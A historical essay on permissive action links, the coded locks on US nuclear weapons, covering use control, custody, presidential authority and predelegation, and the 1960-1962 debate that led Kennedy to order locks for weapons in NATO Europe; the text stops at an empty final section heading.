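# Permissive action links and military resistance to use controls on nuclear weapons

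## What permissive action links are and who held the codes

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock in or on a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone from arming it without the right code. American weapons laboratories began work on the device around 1961. In June 1962 President John F. Kennedy, acting on a memorandum from his science adviser Jerome Wiesner, ordered PALs for the American nuclear weapons then with NATO forces. The US armed services had strongly opposed the idea. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) attributes their opposition to resentment at the suggestion that the military could not be trusted and to fear that locks would make the weapons less reliable. The government still classifies most of the technical detail, and much of the public literature comes from outsiders like Bellovin, a computer-security researcher who never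 held a clearance.

PALs are one form of use control. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control as the positive measures that allow authorized use of a nuclear weapon and prevent or delay unauthorized use. These measures include procedures and guards as well as hardware. The Department of Energy's *Use Control* definition adds that authorized use must be timely.

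### From the code to a weapon that can be armed

While a weapon is locked, a switch inside the PAL interrupts its arming circuits. When a launch order, formally called an emergency action message, arrives in wartime, the crew checks that it is genuine. The order itself or a separate message from a higher headquarters supplies the unlock code. Depending on the model, the crew sets the code on a dial, enters it through a portable controller plugged into the weapon, or sends it from an aircraft's cockpit. If the code is correct, the switch closes and the crew can then arm the weapon.

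American designers follow a rule of "authorization, environment, intent", according to the textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control*. All three conditions must be met before a warhead will detonate. The PAL code provides the authorization. Sensors detect the environment. A missile warhead has to pass through weightlessness, and an artillery shell has to undergo an acceleration thousands of times that of gravity. The crew shows intent through a distinct and deliberate command, such as two missile officers each turning a key.

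The sensors are safety devices. In his testimony to a Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Feaver (2017) explains that they keep a warhead from exploding if someone drops or bumps it. They do not protect against mutiny, since a disloyal crew flying a normal mission would satisfy every sensor on board.

Guards can protect a nuclear weapon only while they are loyal and able to overpower anyone trying to take it. The two-person rule, which forbids anyone from being alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls, stops a single disturbed person but is much less effective against two people acting together. Human checks also become less reliable over time. In 2007 the US Air Force mistakenly flew six live warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana and lost track of them for 36 hours. Five separate checks should have caught the error. If each check independently missed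 one error in ten, all five would miss only one in 100,000, but *Nuclear Command and Control* attributes the failure to people relying on one another and slacking off. A PAL prevents a weapon's use even when everyone beside it wants to fire it, provided that none of them has the code.

### From dials to twelve digits

The open literature describes roughly six types. The letters in the table are the official category names.

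| Type | Code length | Limit on wrong tries | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical combination lock | Three digits, later four | None reported | Later locks let two people hold half the combination each |
| Category A | Four digits (some accounts give five) | None reported | Electromechanical switch for missile warheads, worked from a portable controller |
| Category B | Not reported separately | On later models | Made for bombs; crews could enter the code from the cockpit, relock the weapon and change the code |
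| Category C | Six digits | Too many wrong codes disable the weapon | Possibly only a later form of Category B |
| Category D | Six digits | Too many wrong codes disable the weapon | Accepts several codes, including codes for training |
| Category F | Twelve digits | Too many wrong codes disable the weapon | Similar to Category D, with a longer code |

The move to several codes followed a change in war plans. In the early 1960s, planners thought mainly of releasing every weapon or none. Once the doctrine shifted toward measured responses, a president needed to unlock a chosen batch, such as all the nuclear artillery in Germany, and leave the rest locked. The weapons laboratories also found that people could not reliably use codes of more than twelve digits under battlefield conditions, which limited the length of the codes. New types replaced old ones slowly, and some twenty years after development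 began, about half the American warheads in Europe still had four-digit locks.

Some use controls are in the missile or aircraft that carries the warhead. They block launch or release, whereas a PAL blocks arming. Both require a code that someone else has to send.

### Always and never

The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it and never detonate otherwise. Feaver calls this always/never problem a dilemma because measures that help meet one requirement can make the other harder to meet.

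Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose that somebody with access to a country's weapons tries to use one without authority once in a thousand years, on average, and that guards and the two-person rule defeat half of these attempts. The chance of an unauthorized explosion is then 1 in 2,000 a year, or about 1.5 percent over thirty years. Suppose the country then fits locks, which stop all the remaining attempts except the one in fifty in which a plotter has the code. The chance drops to 1 in 100,000 a year, or 0.03 percent over thirty years.

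The price appears when a valid order arrives. Say that without locks a crew receives the order and carries it out 95 percent of the time. With locks the code must also arrive intact and the crew must enter it correctly, and suppose that this works 98 percent of the time:

0.95 × 0.98 = 0.931

With the lock, about 93 of every hundred weapons that the president orders into use work, down from 95 without it. By this measure, the loss of reliability looks small.

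A skeptical general could fairly reply that this calculation leaves out the enemy. Feaver points out that adversaries have a strong incentive to strike early in a crisis if they believe a clever first strike could make the American arsenal unusable. If doubts about the locks raised the chance of nuclear war from 1 in 1,000 a year to 1.5 in 1,000, the increase of 0.0005 a year would slightly exceed the 0.00049 that the locks saved, even if a nuclear war counted as no worse than a single unauthorized explosion. The argument therefore depends less on the two lost weapons than on whether locks can fail all at once and whether an enemy thinks they can.

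The US military tries to measure the "always" side. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, examines a 2020 instruction from Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces. The instruction requires the services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and take every necessary step within the time limit. The timed period runs from transmission of the message to release of the weapon and includes PAL operations. The results are secret. Under one published standard, for the radio link between airborne command posts and missile silos, 99 percent connectivity is fully satisfactory and anything below 96 percent is unacceptable. Connectivity is a different quantity from the one in the example, but an officer who works to such margins will take a difference of two percentage points seriously.

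### Custody and control

Custody means physically holding a weapon, and control is the power to prevent or permit its use. In the first years of the nuclear age, the two were nearly the same. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of American bombs to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. When Secretary of Defense James Forrestal raised the question of moving them to the military in July 1948, President Harry Truman replied that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, points out that the bombs had no locks, so whoever possessed one could set it off. Keeping them from the armed forces was about the only physical control Truman had.

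Burr (2025), in *Presidents and the "Nuclear Football"*, recounts how President Dwight Eisenhower transferred custody of most nuclear weapons to the Department of Defense. Many were then placed with forces in the field, including allied forces abroad, a practice called dispersal. A coded lock lets a government disperse weapons and still control their use, because the unit holding a weapon needs a code held by someone higher in the chain of command.

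### The president and the lock

In the United States today, only the president can lawfully order the use of nuclear weapons. The president doesn't need anyone else's agreement and has no legal duty to consult anyone. The National Security Council wrote this down as policy in September 1948, and the Department of Defense reaffirmed it in 2024.

Knight-Boyle describes how a launch order would travel. A military aide follows the president with a briefcase, the "football", which holds war plans and communications equipment. The president also has a card, the "biscuit", with a code to prove their identity to a command center, most likely the one in the Pentagon. Officers there turn the decision into a launch order of about 150 characters, which could take one minute. The order identifies the chosen plan and the time of launch, and includes authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons.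 Crews check the authentication codes against a sealed card from a safe before proceeding.

The president carries a card, often called "the nuclear codes", whose code only shows that the caller is the president. Bellovin also distinguishes the authorization codes in the football from PAL codes, and reports that air force bases hold PAL codes in encrypted form. The law requires a presidential decision, but military personnel handle the code that opens the lock.

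PALs therefore constrain the president's subordinates but not the president. Other parts of the system also make a presidential order hard to block. Five two-officer crews control each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and two crews' votes are enough to launch, so the missiles would still launch if the six officers in the other crews refused. Human judgment is the only safeguard against a reckless order. Feaver notes that the military trains its members to refuse illegal orders, and former officials told Knight-Boyle that a president could not simply start a nuclear war on a whim. They may be right, but that restraint would have to come from advisers, lawyers and commanders, because the right code unlocks a PAL whether or not the order is lawful.

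### Decapitation and advance authority

A system with one person at the top is vulnerable to decapitation, an attack that kills the leaders who can order retaliation or cuts them off from their forces. If the attack succeeds, the weapons may survive with nobody left to release them.

Before PALs existed, Eisenhower worried that commanders might be unable to reach the president during an attack, because warning of an attack was poor and so were the links between the White House and the forces. At a National Security Council meeting in February 1956, he asked the members to imagine a commander whose radar showed enemy bombers about to attack him, and suggested that the commander would use every weapon he had. Eisenhower's solution was advance authority, also called predelegation, which allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. In April 1956 he authorized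 air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957 and instructions for the commanders of the main nuclear forces in late 1959. Revisions to those instructions continued into May 1960.

*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) shows that Eisenhower gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons while trying to keep control over that authority. He objected to a draft that might have let a "local commander" decide, and he wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the text. The instructions covered major attacks and lapsed as soon as a commander could reach the president or a successor. They did not always require the enemy to use nuclear weapons first. If Soviet-bloc armies had overrun American forces in West Germany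 with tanks and artillery, the US commander in Europe could have responded with nuclear weapons.

Commanders had still more discretion over using nuclear weapons in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, where they could decide for themselves that contacting the president would take too long. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, explained this to President Lyndon Johnson in his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*. Eisenhower had thought the decision to use nuclear weapons much less serious when they would hit only military forces.

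Kennedy left the instructions in place, although Bundy had warned him in January 1961 that a commander who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". They were still in force during the Cuban missile crisis. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) reports that in January 1963 Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara said he worried that a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack, and concluded that only the president should decide to launch. It also reports that McNamara nonetheless recommended in March 1964 that Johnson renew the instructions, which Johnson did.

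By then the orders had a code name, Furtherance. Burr (2012), in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*, found that they called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. The response would be the same whichever country was responsible, and even if the attack was conventional or accidental. In October 1968 Johnson's civilian and military advisers unanimously urged him to change the orders, and he agreed. Commanders could now make a limited response against the country that had attacked, and had to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

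The later record is thin. The National Security Archive cites work by Bruce Blair, an analyst at the Brookings Institution, indicating that advance authority lasted at least through the late 1980s. According to Knight-Boyle, the last formal grant, which let the commander of North American air defense use low-yield weapons under severe restrictions, appears to have ended in 1992. Burr wrote more cautiously in 2012 that the public record did not show whether any such authority survived. The 1992 date is the best available, but outsiders cannot confirm it because the practice stayed secret for decades.

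### Where the code sits

In 1959, a commander with custody of unlocked weapons needed only advance authority to fire them. Once the weapons have PALs, a commander with that authority also needs the code, but one who has the code can fire them without permission.

Who a PAL stops depends on who holds the code. If the crew keeps it in their own safe, the PAL stops thieves and perhaps an ally's soldiers, but not the crew. If a regional headquarters holds it, the crew can no longer act alone, though the commander there still can. Bellovin quotes a senior general's fear that Thomas Power, the head of Strategic Air Command, "was not stable" and had the power to launch his force. Locks would not have stopped Power if his own headquarters held the codes. Keeping the codes only in Washington would have stopped him, but then a few warheads on Washington might have left all the locked weapons unusable.

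The earlier example extends to this choice. Suppose each person who holds the code has a 30 percent chance of being dead or out of contact after an attack, and a 1 in 20,000 chance each year of wrongly releasing the code and a weapon then going off. Suppose also that these chances are independent from one holder to the next.

| Who can release the code | Chance that an attack leaves nobody able to | Chance of wrongful use each year |
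|---|---|---|
| One holder | 30% | 1 in 20,000 |
| Any one of three holders | 2.7% | About 1 in 6,700 |
| Any one of ten holders | 0.0006% | 1 in 2,000 |
| Any two of ten holders together | 0.014% | About 1 in 9 million |

If ten people can each release the code alone, the risk of wrongful use is 1 in 2,000 a year, the same as with no locks. The last row looks far better on both measures, but its final figure is too good because it assumes that two holders go wrong independently in the same year, when in practice one would persuade the other.

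Mathematics, as well as office rules, can require two holders to act together. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, fear of a Soviet decapitation strike in the late 1970s helped inspire a branch of mathematics called secret sharing, which George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979. As a toy example, suppose the code is 7 and a randomly chosen step is 3, so successive holders get 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can work out the step from their numbers and count back to 7. A holder who has only the number 10 learns nothing about the code, because every possible code leads to 10 with some step. Real schemes use larger numbers and can set more complex rules. For example, if the head of government is dead, two cabinet ministers, three generals, or one minister and two generals could together arm a weapon.

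None of this determines who should hold the code or whether people will respect the arrangement. Feaver separates the hardware of nuclear control, such as the PAL, from its "software", the rules about who has the codes and who may pass them on, and from the people who work under those rules. He told the Senate that past reviews had found more problems with the rules and the people than with the hardware. He also described a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from senior levels give subordinates a stronger incentive to find work-arounds that their superiors may not know about, especially when the restrictions risk leaving subordinates unable to do their jobs. Strategic Air Command had locks on its Minuteman missiles but reportedly kept the unlock code at eight zeros for years.

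## The decision to lock nuclear weapons in NATO, 1960 to 1962

Coded locks began as a response to a legal problem on allied airfields. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 barred foreign governments from possessing American nuclear weapons. From December 1957 the United States nevertheless offered its NATO allies warheads for their own missiles and aircraft, on the understanding that Americans would keep custody until war broke out. The Act never used the word "custody", and NATO's military headquarters in Europe took the term to mean that an outsider could get at a weapon only by an act of force. According to the Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), nobody specified how much force.

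With slower weapons, American custodians could meet this standard by holding back a part. The warhead of an Honest John battlefield rocket stayed in storage in peacetime, and even after a crew fitted it to the rocket, an American kept the arming plug it needed to detonate. Nike Hercules air defense missiles had to stand ready on their launchers, so Americans kept the arming plugs, the motor igniters and control of the firing console. The longer-range Thor and Jupiter missiles had no vital part that a custodian could remove without slowing the launch too much, so custody of their warheads depended only on an agreement between governments and an American's control of the launch.

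In January 1960 General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, decided to put allied strike forces on quick reaction alert, with complete American weapons aboard allied aircraft and missiles. The procedures took effect in July. Yet Defense Department witnesses had assured Congress in 1958 that the nuclear components would be kept apart from the aircraft or missile. Senator Clinton Anderson thought that loading an American bomb onto an allied aircraft created joint custody, which would require a change in the law. Representative Chet Holifield thought the law would be broken at takeoff. The Defense and State Departments saw no violation. The State Department added that the president had the constitutional power to let armed allied aircraft take off once an enemy attack was imminent.

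### The tour of allied bases

Anderson and Holifield belonged to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw military and civilian nuclear programs. In November and December 1960 Holifield took a subcommittee to Europe to look at the weapons. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, went along as scientific adviser.

*Harold M. Agnew* (Garwin, 2015) describes the arrangements for alert aircraft in Germany. American nuclear bombs hung on German-owned fighters with German pilots. To start a war by himself, a pilot would have had to get past one American soldier, who stood at the end of the runway with an automatic rifle and orders to shoot at any aircraft leaving with a nuclear weapon. Agnew remembered advising one such guard what to do if he ever became worried. Gizmodo quotes the advice as "shoot at those things and don't worry about it",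 meaning the bombs.

The visitors also found a bomb with a safety wire that somebody had pulled out and pushed only partway back in. The wire was supposed to stop a small propeller on the bomb from turning until the bomb fell away from the wing. With the wire out of place, the propeller could have spun in flight and begun to arm the bomb while it was still attached to the aircraft. Garwin thinks a hard landing would then have been much more likely to cause a nuclear explosion.

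Agnew already knew of a device that might help with the pilots. Engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that designed most of the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, were adding environmental sensors to warheads as a safety measure. Sensors could not protect demolition charges, because soldiers put these in place and leave them there, so they go through no distinctive motion. Donald Wilkes of Sandia had therefore invented a switch inside the weapon that closed only when it received a particular series of electrical pulses from outside. Agnew realized that whoever knew the series would control the weapon, even if someone else physically held it. He and Donald Cotter of Sandia proposed such a switch for all American nuclear weapons on foreign soil. An early version took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock after two custodians had entered the code.

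Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, had already called for a coded lock in 1958. Garwin reports that Agnew learned of their study only in 2012.

Holifield's subcommittee submitted its report early in 1961, just as Kennedy took office. The Department of Defense history quotes it at length. The committee accused the State and Defense Departments of failing to comply with the intent of the Atomic Energy Act, and expressed "serious doubt" that American custodians' limited possession of weapons on alert aircraft met the act's terms. It complained that officers had settled custody rules with their counterparts in allied services, when governments should have agreed on the rules and Congress should have reviewed them. The committee wrote that if the Pentagon wanted allies to share possession, it should openly ask for a new law. The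 report's recommendations included better communications, protection of weapons against rifle fire and X-ray inspection, and coded locks on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe.

Some of this dispute was about disclosure, because the committee resented having learned of the alert procedures only by asking. But officials in the new administration, who had no congressional prerogatives to defend, soon described the same conditions.

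### What Acheson heard

On 21 February 1961, officials briefed Dean Acheson, the former secretary of state, who was leading a review of NATO policy for Kennedy. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records the briefing, but censors have removed the names of the allied countries. Wiesner, the science adviser, described an airfield where allied F-84F fighter-bombers stood ready to leave within five minutes. One American officer sat beside a telephone in the pilots' ready room. Two aircraft with bombs attached stood inside a fence. Four guards stood outside it, and one American serviceman inside had custody of both bombs. Wiesner said the pilots could have taken off with the bombs if they had wanted to. He concluded that the American military had been "operating illegally" and that Holifield was partly right.

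Marvin Stern, a Pentagon official who worked on strategic weapons, had come to the subject through a six-month study of the safety and stability of nuclear forces in the United States. He told Acheson that a few enemy weapons could destroy the top headquarters in Washington, Omaha and Norfolk, and that in theory no order to retaliate would ever go out. The military did not worry about this. Officers told him that aircraft commanders were loyal Americans who would know that a war was on and would attack.

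Stern objected to that answer because commanders acting without coordination would miss many of their targets and might attack when there was no war. Lincoln Air Force Base, for example, was about forty miles from Strategic Air Command's headquarters at Omaha. If a bomb exploded by accident at Omaha, a bomber commander at Lincoln could see the mushroom cloud and think that the Soviet Union had struck.

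Stern thought such an accident quite possible. Four weeks earlier, a B-52 had lost a wing over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and as one of its weapons fell out, lanyards tripped some of the safety devices into the armed position. A Nike Hercules battery had mistakenly launched a missile, one of the half that carried conventional rather than nuclear explosives. At a depot in Seneca, New York, a serviceman had screwed two parts of a warhead together and closed all its circuits. Stern judged the situation in NATO to be at least as bad.

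These accidents supported better safety switches more directly than locks. A lock adds a break in the arming circuit, which is why Stern treated the two together, but a safety switch can do the same without anyone sending a code. His stronger evidence for locks was about how people behaved. He distrusted the rule that American and allied officers must each turn a key, because a congressman had found the American key hanging on a control room wall.

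Stern also told Acheson that American bombers already had a similar control. The "go" signal to bombers in flight included information that the crew had to apply to the weapon before it would work, at least on newer types. The censors removed the details. Stern said the same principle could extend to Europe. Albert Wohlstetter, a RAND strategist, suggested giving host countries their own code, so that a weapon would need two. Henry Owen of the State Department asked whether a lock could require signals from NATO's commander, the United States and the host country together, and others in the group said this was perfectly feasible.

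### Stern's interlock

A month later, on 22 March 1961, Stern put his proposal to Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense. He wanted to build an "interlock" into each weapon that would keep it untriggered until someone with the key made it ready. He wrote that an accidental detonation still had a "finite probability" despite all the safety devices then in use. On 16 July, John Pender, a State Department lawyer, analyzed the proposal in the department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961) and distinguished three dangers that it was meant to address. How much the interlock would help depended on whether it was mechanical or electronic.

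| Danger | Mechanical interlock | Electronic interlock |
|---|---|---|
| A local commander, unsure that orders will reach him, fires on a real or supposed attacker | Little help | Would prevent it |
| Orders arrive too late, and the enemy destroys the weapons first | Little help | Some help, since the unlocking could serve as a final warning or an order to fire |
| Allied troops seize a weapon and fire it | Would reduce or end the danger | Would prevent it |
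| Availability | Ready, or nearly so | Some years away |

The columns differ because of where the key would be. The electronic lock Pender had in mind would run on its own signals, separate from the existing communications network, so someone far from the weapon could keep it locked or unlock it. With a mechanical lock, the people at the site would need the key or the combination. That would keep allied troops from using a stolen weapon, but an American commander who had the key could still fire too early. The Pentagon could get the mechanical lock quickly, but it would leave American officers' freedom mostly intact.

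Pender also corrected Stern's suggestion that the interlock would help satisfy the legal requirement of custody. He answered that a lock helped with control but not with custody, because it would not stop anybody from seizing a weapon or getting access to it. He expected the dispute with the Joint Committee over custody to continue, although a lock would probably take away the main reason for stealing a weapon.

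### The Joint Chiefs' reply

The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, gave their view about two months after Stern's memorandum. The President and the Bomb's *Atomic Stockpiles Memorandum* (2018) notes that the scan of Pender's critique does not include either Pentagon paper. This account of the Chiefs' case therefore relies on Pender, an opponent who chose what to quote and paraphrased the rest.

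"No single device can be expected to increase both safety and readiness," the Chiefs wrote. They considered the weapons in Europe "adequately safe" within the limits set by operational requirements. A force that must react quickly cannot also have absolute security, so somebody had to balance military need against trust among the NATO allies, faith in military command and discipline, American law, and international politics. Pender understood the Chiefs to mean that the armed forces should do most of this weighing. The Chiefs were suspicious of anything that might let someone bypass the established chain of command, and they concluded that the stockpile program needed no changes.

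The Chiefs' sentence about safety and readiness states the always/never problem as an objection. Pender dismissed it as begging the question and raising a false issue, without further argument. He could have argued that a device that made weapons much safer was worth having even if it slightly reduced readiness. But he didn't estimate the loss of readiness, which wasn't obviously small. Opening the early Sandia switch took two and a half minutes, half the time an alert pilot had to get off the ground. The code also had to get through, and the government's own review later that year found European communications so vulnerable that the enemy might destroy the weapons before anybody could authorize their use. The Chiefs had identified a real weakness, and a lock on its own would have made it worse.

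The Chiefs' claim that the weapons were adequately safe was weaker. Pender objected that the phrase could mean almost anything, because the operational requirements set the standard. If the requirement was to have a bomb on an allied aircraft ready to leave within five minutes, then one serviceman inside a fence might count as adequate. Nobody outside the military could tell where planners had compromised on safety. Pender also noticed that the Chiefs said custodians had the knowledge and means to destroy their weapons if an enemy was about to capture them, but gave no similar assurance about seizure by allied forces, the danger that had alarmed both the congressmen and Wiesner.

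Each side could accuse the other of bypassing the chain of command. Officers who feared that locks would let Washington go around them had understood the proposal correctly. Pender read Stern as leaving the normal route for orders unchanged, but in the same critique he remarked that an electronic interlock, taken to its conclusion, might let the president personally control the final arming of weapons, and that this would appeal to people concerned about civilian control of the military.

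A different kind of bypassing disturbed Pender most. He gathered from the general tenor of the Chiefs' paper that units in the field would use their weapons almost automatically once they thought they were under attack, without waiting for the president. He cited page numbers for this impression but did not quote the passages. It matches what officers had told Stern about loyal aircraft commanders. Eisenhower had also given some senior commanders advance authority, so a few decisions made without the president would have been legitimate, but that authority never extended to every battery commander who saw aircraft overhead.

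Acheson's review had meanwhile recommended that local commanders be ordered never to use nuclear weapons, even in self-defense, without explicit authority from the president or the president's delegate. According to the Department of Defense, the Chiefs also resisted the review's wider proposals, replying that NATO strategy as Norstad interpreted it already allowed for a flexible response. They also considered the existing arrangements for the weapons' safety adequate.

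The most fundamental disagreement was over who should weigh military readiness against legal and diplomatic concerns, because the answer would decide all the other disputes. Pender proposed that the military say what readiness required, other departments judge the legal and diplomatic consequences, and the president settle any disagreements. As an example of what happened without this division of labor, he cited the Chiefs' use of political considerations to justify equipping certain Turkish forces with nuclear weapons on alert, when nobody had asked the State Department. Italian negotiators kept asking American diplomats whether the weapons were safe, and a single accident could have ended the program in Italy.

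The State Department had its own stake in this, since Pender wanted his department to have a say and had been waiting months for the Pentagon's cooperation. His point still holds. The Chiefs had weighed how long a crew takes to arm a bomb against whether an ally's possession of an American bomb breaks an act of Congress, and only the first is a military question.

### The Berlin crisis and the Partridge task force

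As the crisis over Berlin grew, Kennedy wrote to McNamara on 31 August 1961 to ask that a task force under General Earle Partridge, a retired Air Force officer, give urgent attention to strengthening control over nuclear weapons in NATO Europe. McNamara sent back a preliminary report on 7 October. An assessment for the president, *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, followed on 31 October. OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence* (2020), which reprints summaries by the National Security Archive, identifies the assessment's sender as Secretary of State Dean Rusk.

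Partridge gave the Chiefs part of what they wanted. He found the safeguards adequate against accidental detonation and against the seizure of weapons meant for American forces, but he recommended stronger custodial procedures for weapons meant for allied units. He also reported that commanders of American nuclear units had orders not to fire, or to make final preparations for firing, without specific authority from the US commander in Europe. Those orders could not physically prevent a commander who disobeyed them from firing. Partridge therefore wanted the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission to give priority to the "permissive link", which McNamara had by then ordered them to develop. Rusk described it to Kennedy as a combination lock, with custodians learning the combination only when firing was authorized.

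By the autumn, a general was recommending the lock. The task force showed much less interest in another of Kennedy's questions, whether the weapons were in the right places. Its first draft omitted the subject. After someone pointed this out, the task force added one sentence in which Partridge called Norstad's deployments appropriate, based on "limited inspections". Members admitted that they had not focused on deployment during their trip to Europe.

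Rusk encouraged Kennedy to press for more. Norstad had said he wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from front-line units, which might fire them to avoid losing them. In a draft letter for the president, Rusk asked how this aim fitted with weapons like the Davy Crockett, a small rocket that was useful only in the hands of front-line troops.

The laboratories also needed guidance. Nobody had told them how well the lock had to perform or where in the chain of command the code would be held, so they had largely set their own goals. Sandia was working on a simple combination lock that would hold out for two to four hours against someone able to take the warhead apart. Scientists at the Livermore laboratory wanted a far more tamper-resistant system, which would take several years to develop and could not go into existing weapons.

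### How the lock became "permissive"

Some of the military's resistance was to the name. Garwin, who helped Wiesner push the device through the White House, writes that it was first called the "preventive action link," that both the concept and the name aroused strong opposition, and that changing "preventive" to "permissive" largely overcame it. According to other accounts, the first name was "prescribed action link," and the armed services insisted on the new one during the Pentagon's studies of 1961. In both versions, officers disliked a word that stressed restriction and found "permissive" easier to accept. The wiring stayed the same, but the new name drew attention to the moment when higher authority lets a crew proceed rather than to the much longer time when it doesn't.

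Neither version fully fits the documents of the time. According to the State Department record of Acheson's briefing, Stern used the phrase "interlock-permissive link" on 21 February 1961, before any of that year's formal studies could have produced a compromise over wording. Rusk in October and Wiesner the following May both wrote "permissive link", without "action". People at the Pentagon were therefore using the word "permissive" early on. The services may well have insisted on it for the official name, but it cannot have originated with their insistence during the later studies. It is still unclear whether anybody first called the device "preventive" or "prescribed", since both names come from recollections written down decades afterward.

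Garwin probably gives the lock's friendlier new name too much credit. He also mentions an Air Force commander who saw that locks would let him deploy his weapons more widely and more safely, which was a practical reason to want them that a name could not provide. In 1961 Agnew went to Paris as Norstad's scientific adviser because colleagues in the Defense Department wanted him to overcome NATO's opposition to the lock, which was evidently still considerable.

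### Wiesner's five alternatives

By the spring of 1962 the hardware was developed enough for a decision. Kennedy asked Wiesner what it would take to put locks on the nuclear weapons in Europe, and Wiesner replied in a memorandum on 29 May. That memorandum and the order that followed make up the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962).

Wiesner began with the purpose of a lock, because different purposes required different equipment. He listed four, in order of technical difficulty. A lock could guard against a single "psychotic" individual. It could meet the legal and political requirements of American control. It could keep American or allied forces from using weapons without authorization in a crisis or in combat. Or it could make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that had seized it by force.

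Wiesner wrote that the government had already partly met the first of these purposes. It could not fully achieve the last until engineers developed a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to get around the lock. He declined to judge the legal question, which he considered beyond the scope of his review, even though the legality of the alert aircraft had started the whole matter. Pender had already explained why a lock might not resolve that question. Wiesner thought the available equipment was good enough for the remaining purposes, because it would give further and "probably decisive" protection against disturbed individuals and would "certainly deter" unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons.

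Most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. For bombs that could not easily take this lock, Wiesner proposed a mechanical combination lock over the socket for the arming plug as a stopgap. The plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and eight-inch artillery shells, would go into safes that could destroy their contents. He proposed nothing for the Davy Crockett, which was too small and might be too close to the front.

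The Atomic Energy Commission had worked out dates and costs for five programs of increasing size.

| Alternative | Weapons covered | Installation complete | Total cost | Cost in fiscal year 1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy; bombs for allied aircraft on alert, four aircraft to a squadron | June 1963 | $2.9 million | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million | $7.8 million |
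| III | All weapons for allied forces, including British systems based in Britain | December 1963 | $10.2 million | $8.7 million |
| IV | The same, plus weapons for American forces committed to NATO, except American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million | $10.7 million |
| V | The same, plus American systems based in Britain and attack aircraft on carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million | $10.7 million |

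The step from Alternative III to Alternative IV was the important one politically. The first three alternatives locked only weapons that allies might misuse, and an American officer could support them without conceding anything about the American military. Alternatives IV and V also locked weapons held by American forces. Those additional locks accounted for $13.2 million of the full program's $23.4 million cost, or 56 percent. Alternative V would cost no more than IV in the first year, but it would take five months longer and $8.2 million more to finish.

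Garwin remembers a much larger sum than Wiesner's $23.4 million. He writes that Wiesner's group calculated the cost for Kennedy only after the program was moving, and that a $20,000 lock on each of 7,000 weapons came to $140 million. At that price, $23.4 million would pay for fewer than 1,200 locks. The two figures may describe different programs, because Wiesner's estimate covered a quick start with cheap combination locks on some of the weapons, and the number of American warheads in Europe kept growing. Wiesner's table is the better guide to what Kennedy had in front of him in June 1962. The Atomic Energy Commission later received a supplementary $23 million for the work.

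Wiesner then turned to the readiness objection. He said the equipment was simple, and he believed people now generally agreed that it would not make the weapons themselves less reliable. He acknowledged that a weapon would not work if its number never arrived from a higher headquarters, but he considered this a problem of communication and management. It could be simple or very complex, depending on who held the numbers and how many different ones there were. In the simplest arrangement, a unit that could receive an order to fire could receive a number with it. He added that if no order could be sent to the unit, there was presumably no control over it anyway.

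He also offered the assurance that commanders could keep the combination numbers at any level and that, "if circumstances demand", higher authority could release them to the American custodian with the unit in the field. The weapons would then be exactly as ready, and under as much control, as they were in 1962.

That greatly weakened the Chiefs' argument that locks must reduce readiness, since the military could have its old readiness back whenever the government agreed. But it also made the lock's benefit reversible. Once the custodian had the number, the lock would no longer restrain the Americans at the site. The third of Wiesner's purposes, control over one's own forces in a crisis, would be lost just when a commander was most likely to ask for the numbers. Wiesner presented this flexibility as an advantage, and it probably was one for winning acceptance in 1962.

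Beyond the crash program, Wiesner recommended two longer-term measures. One was to build an electronic lock into the circuits of all future weapons, so that the option of using it would always exist. The other was research on weapons that would destroy themselves if someone tampered with the lock. He left the choice among the five alternatives to the president. All five were technically possible at relatively small cost, so the president could decide entirely on policy grounds.

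### The halt to dispersal and the president's order

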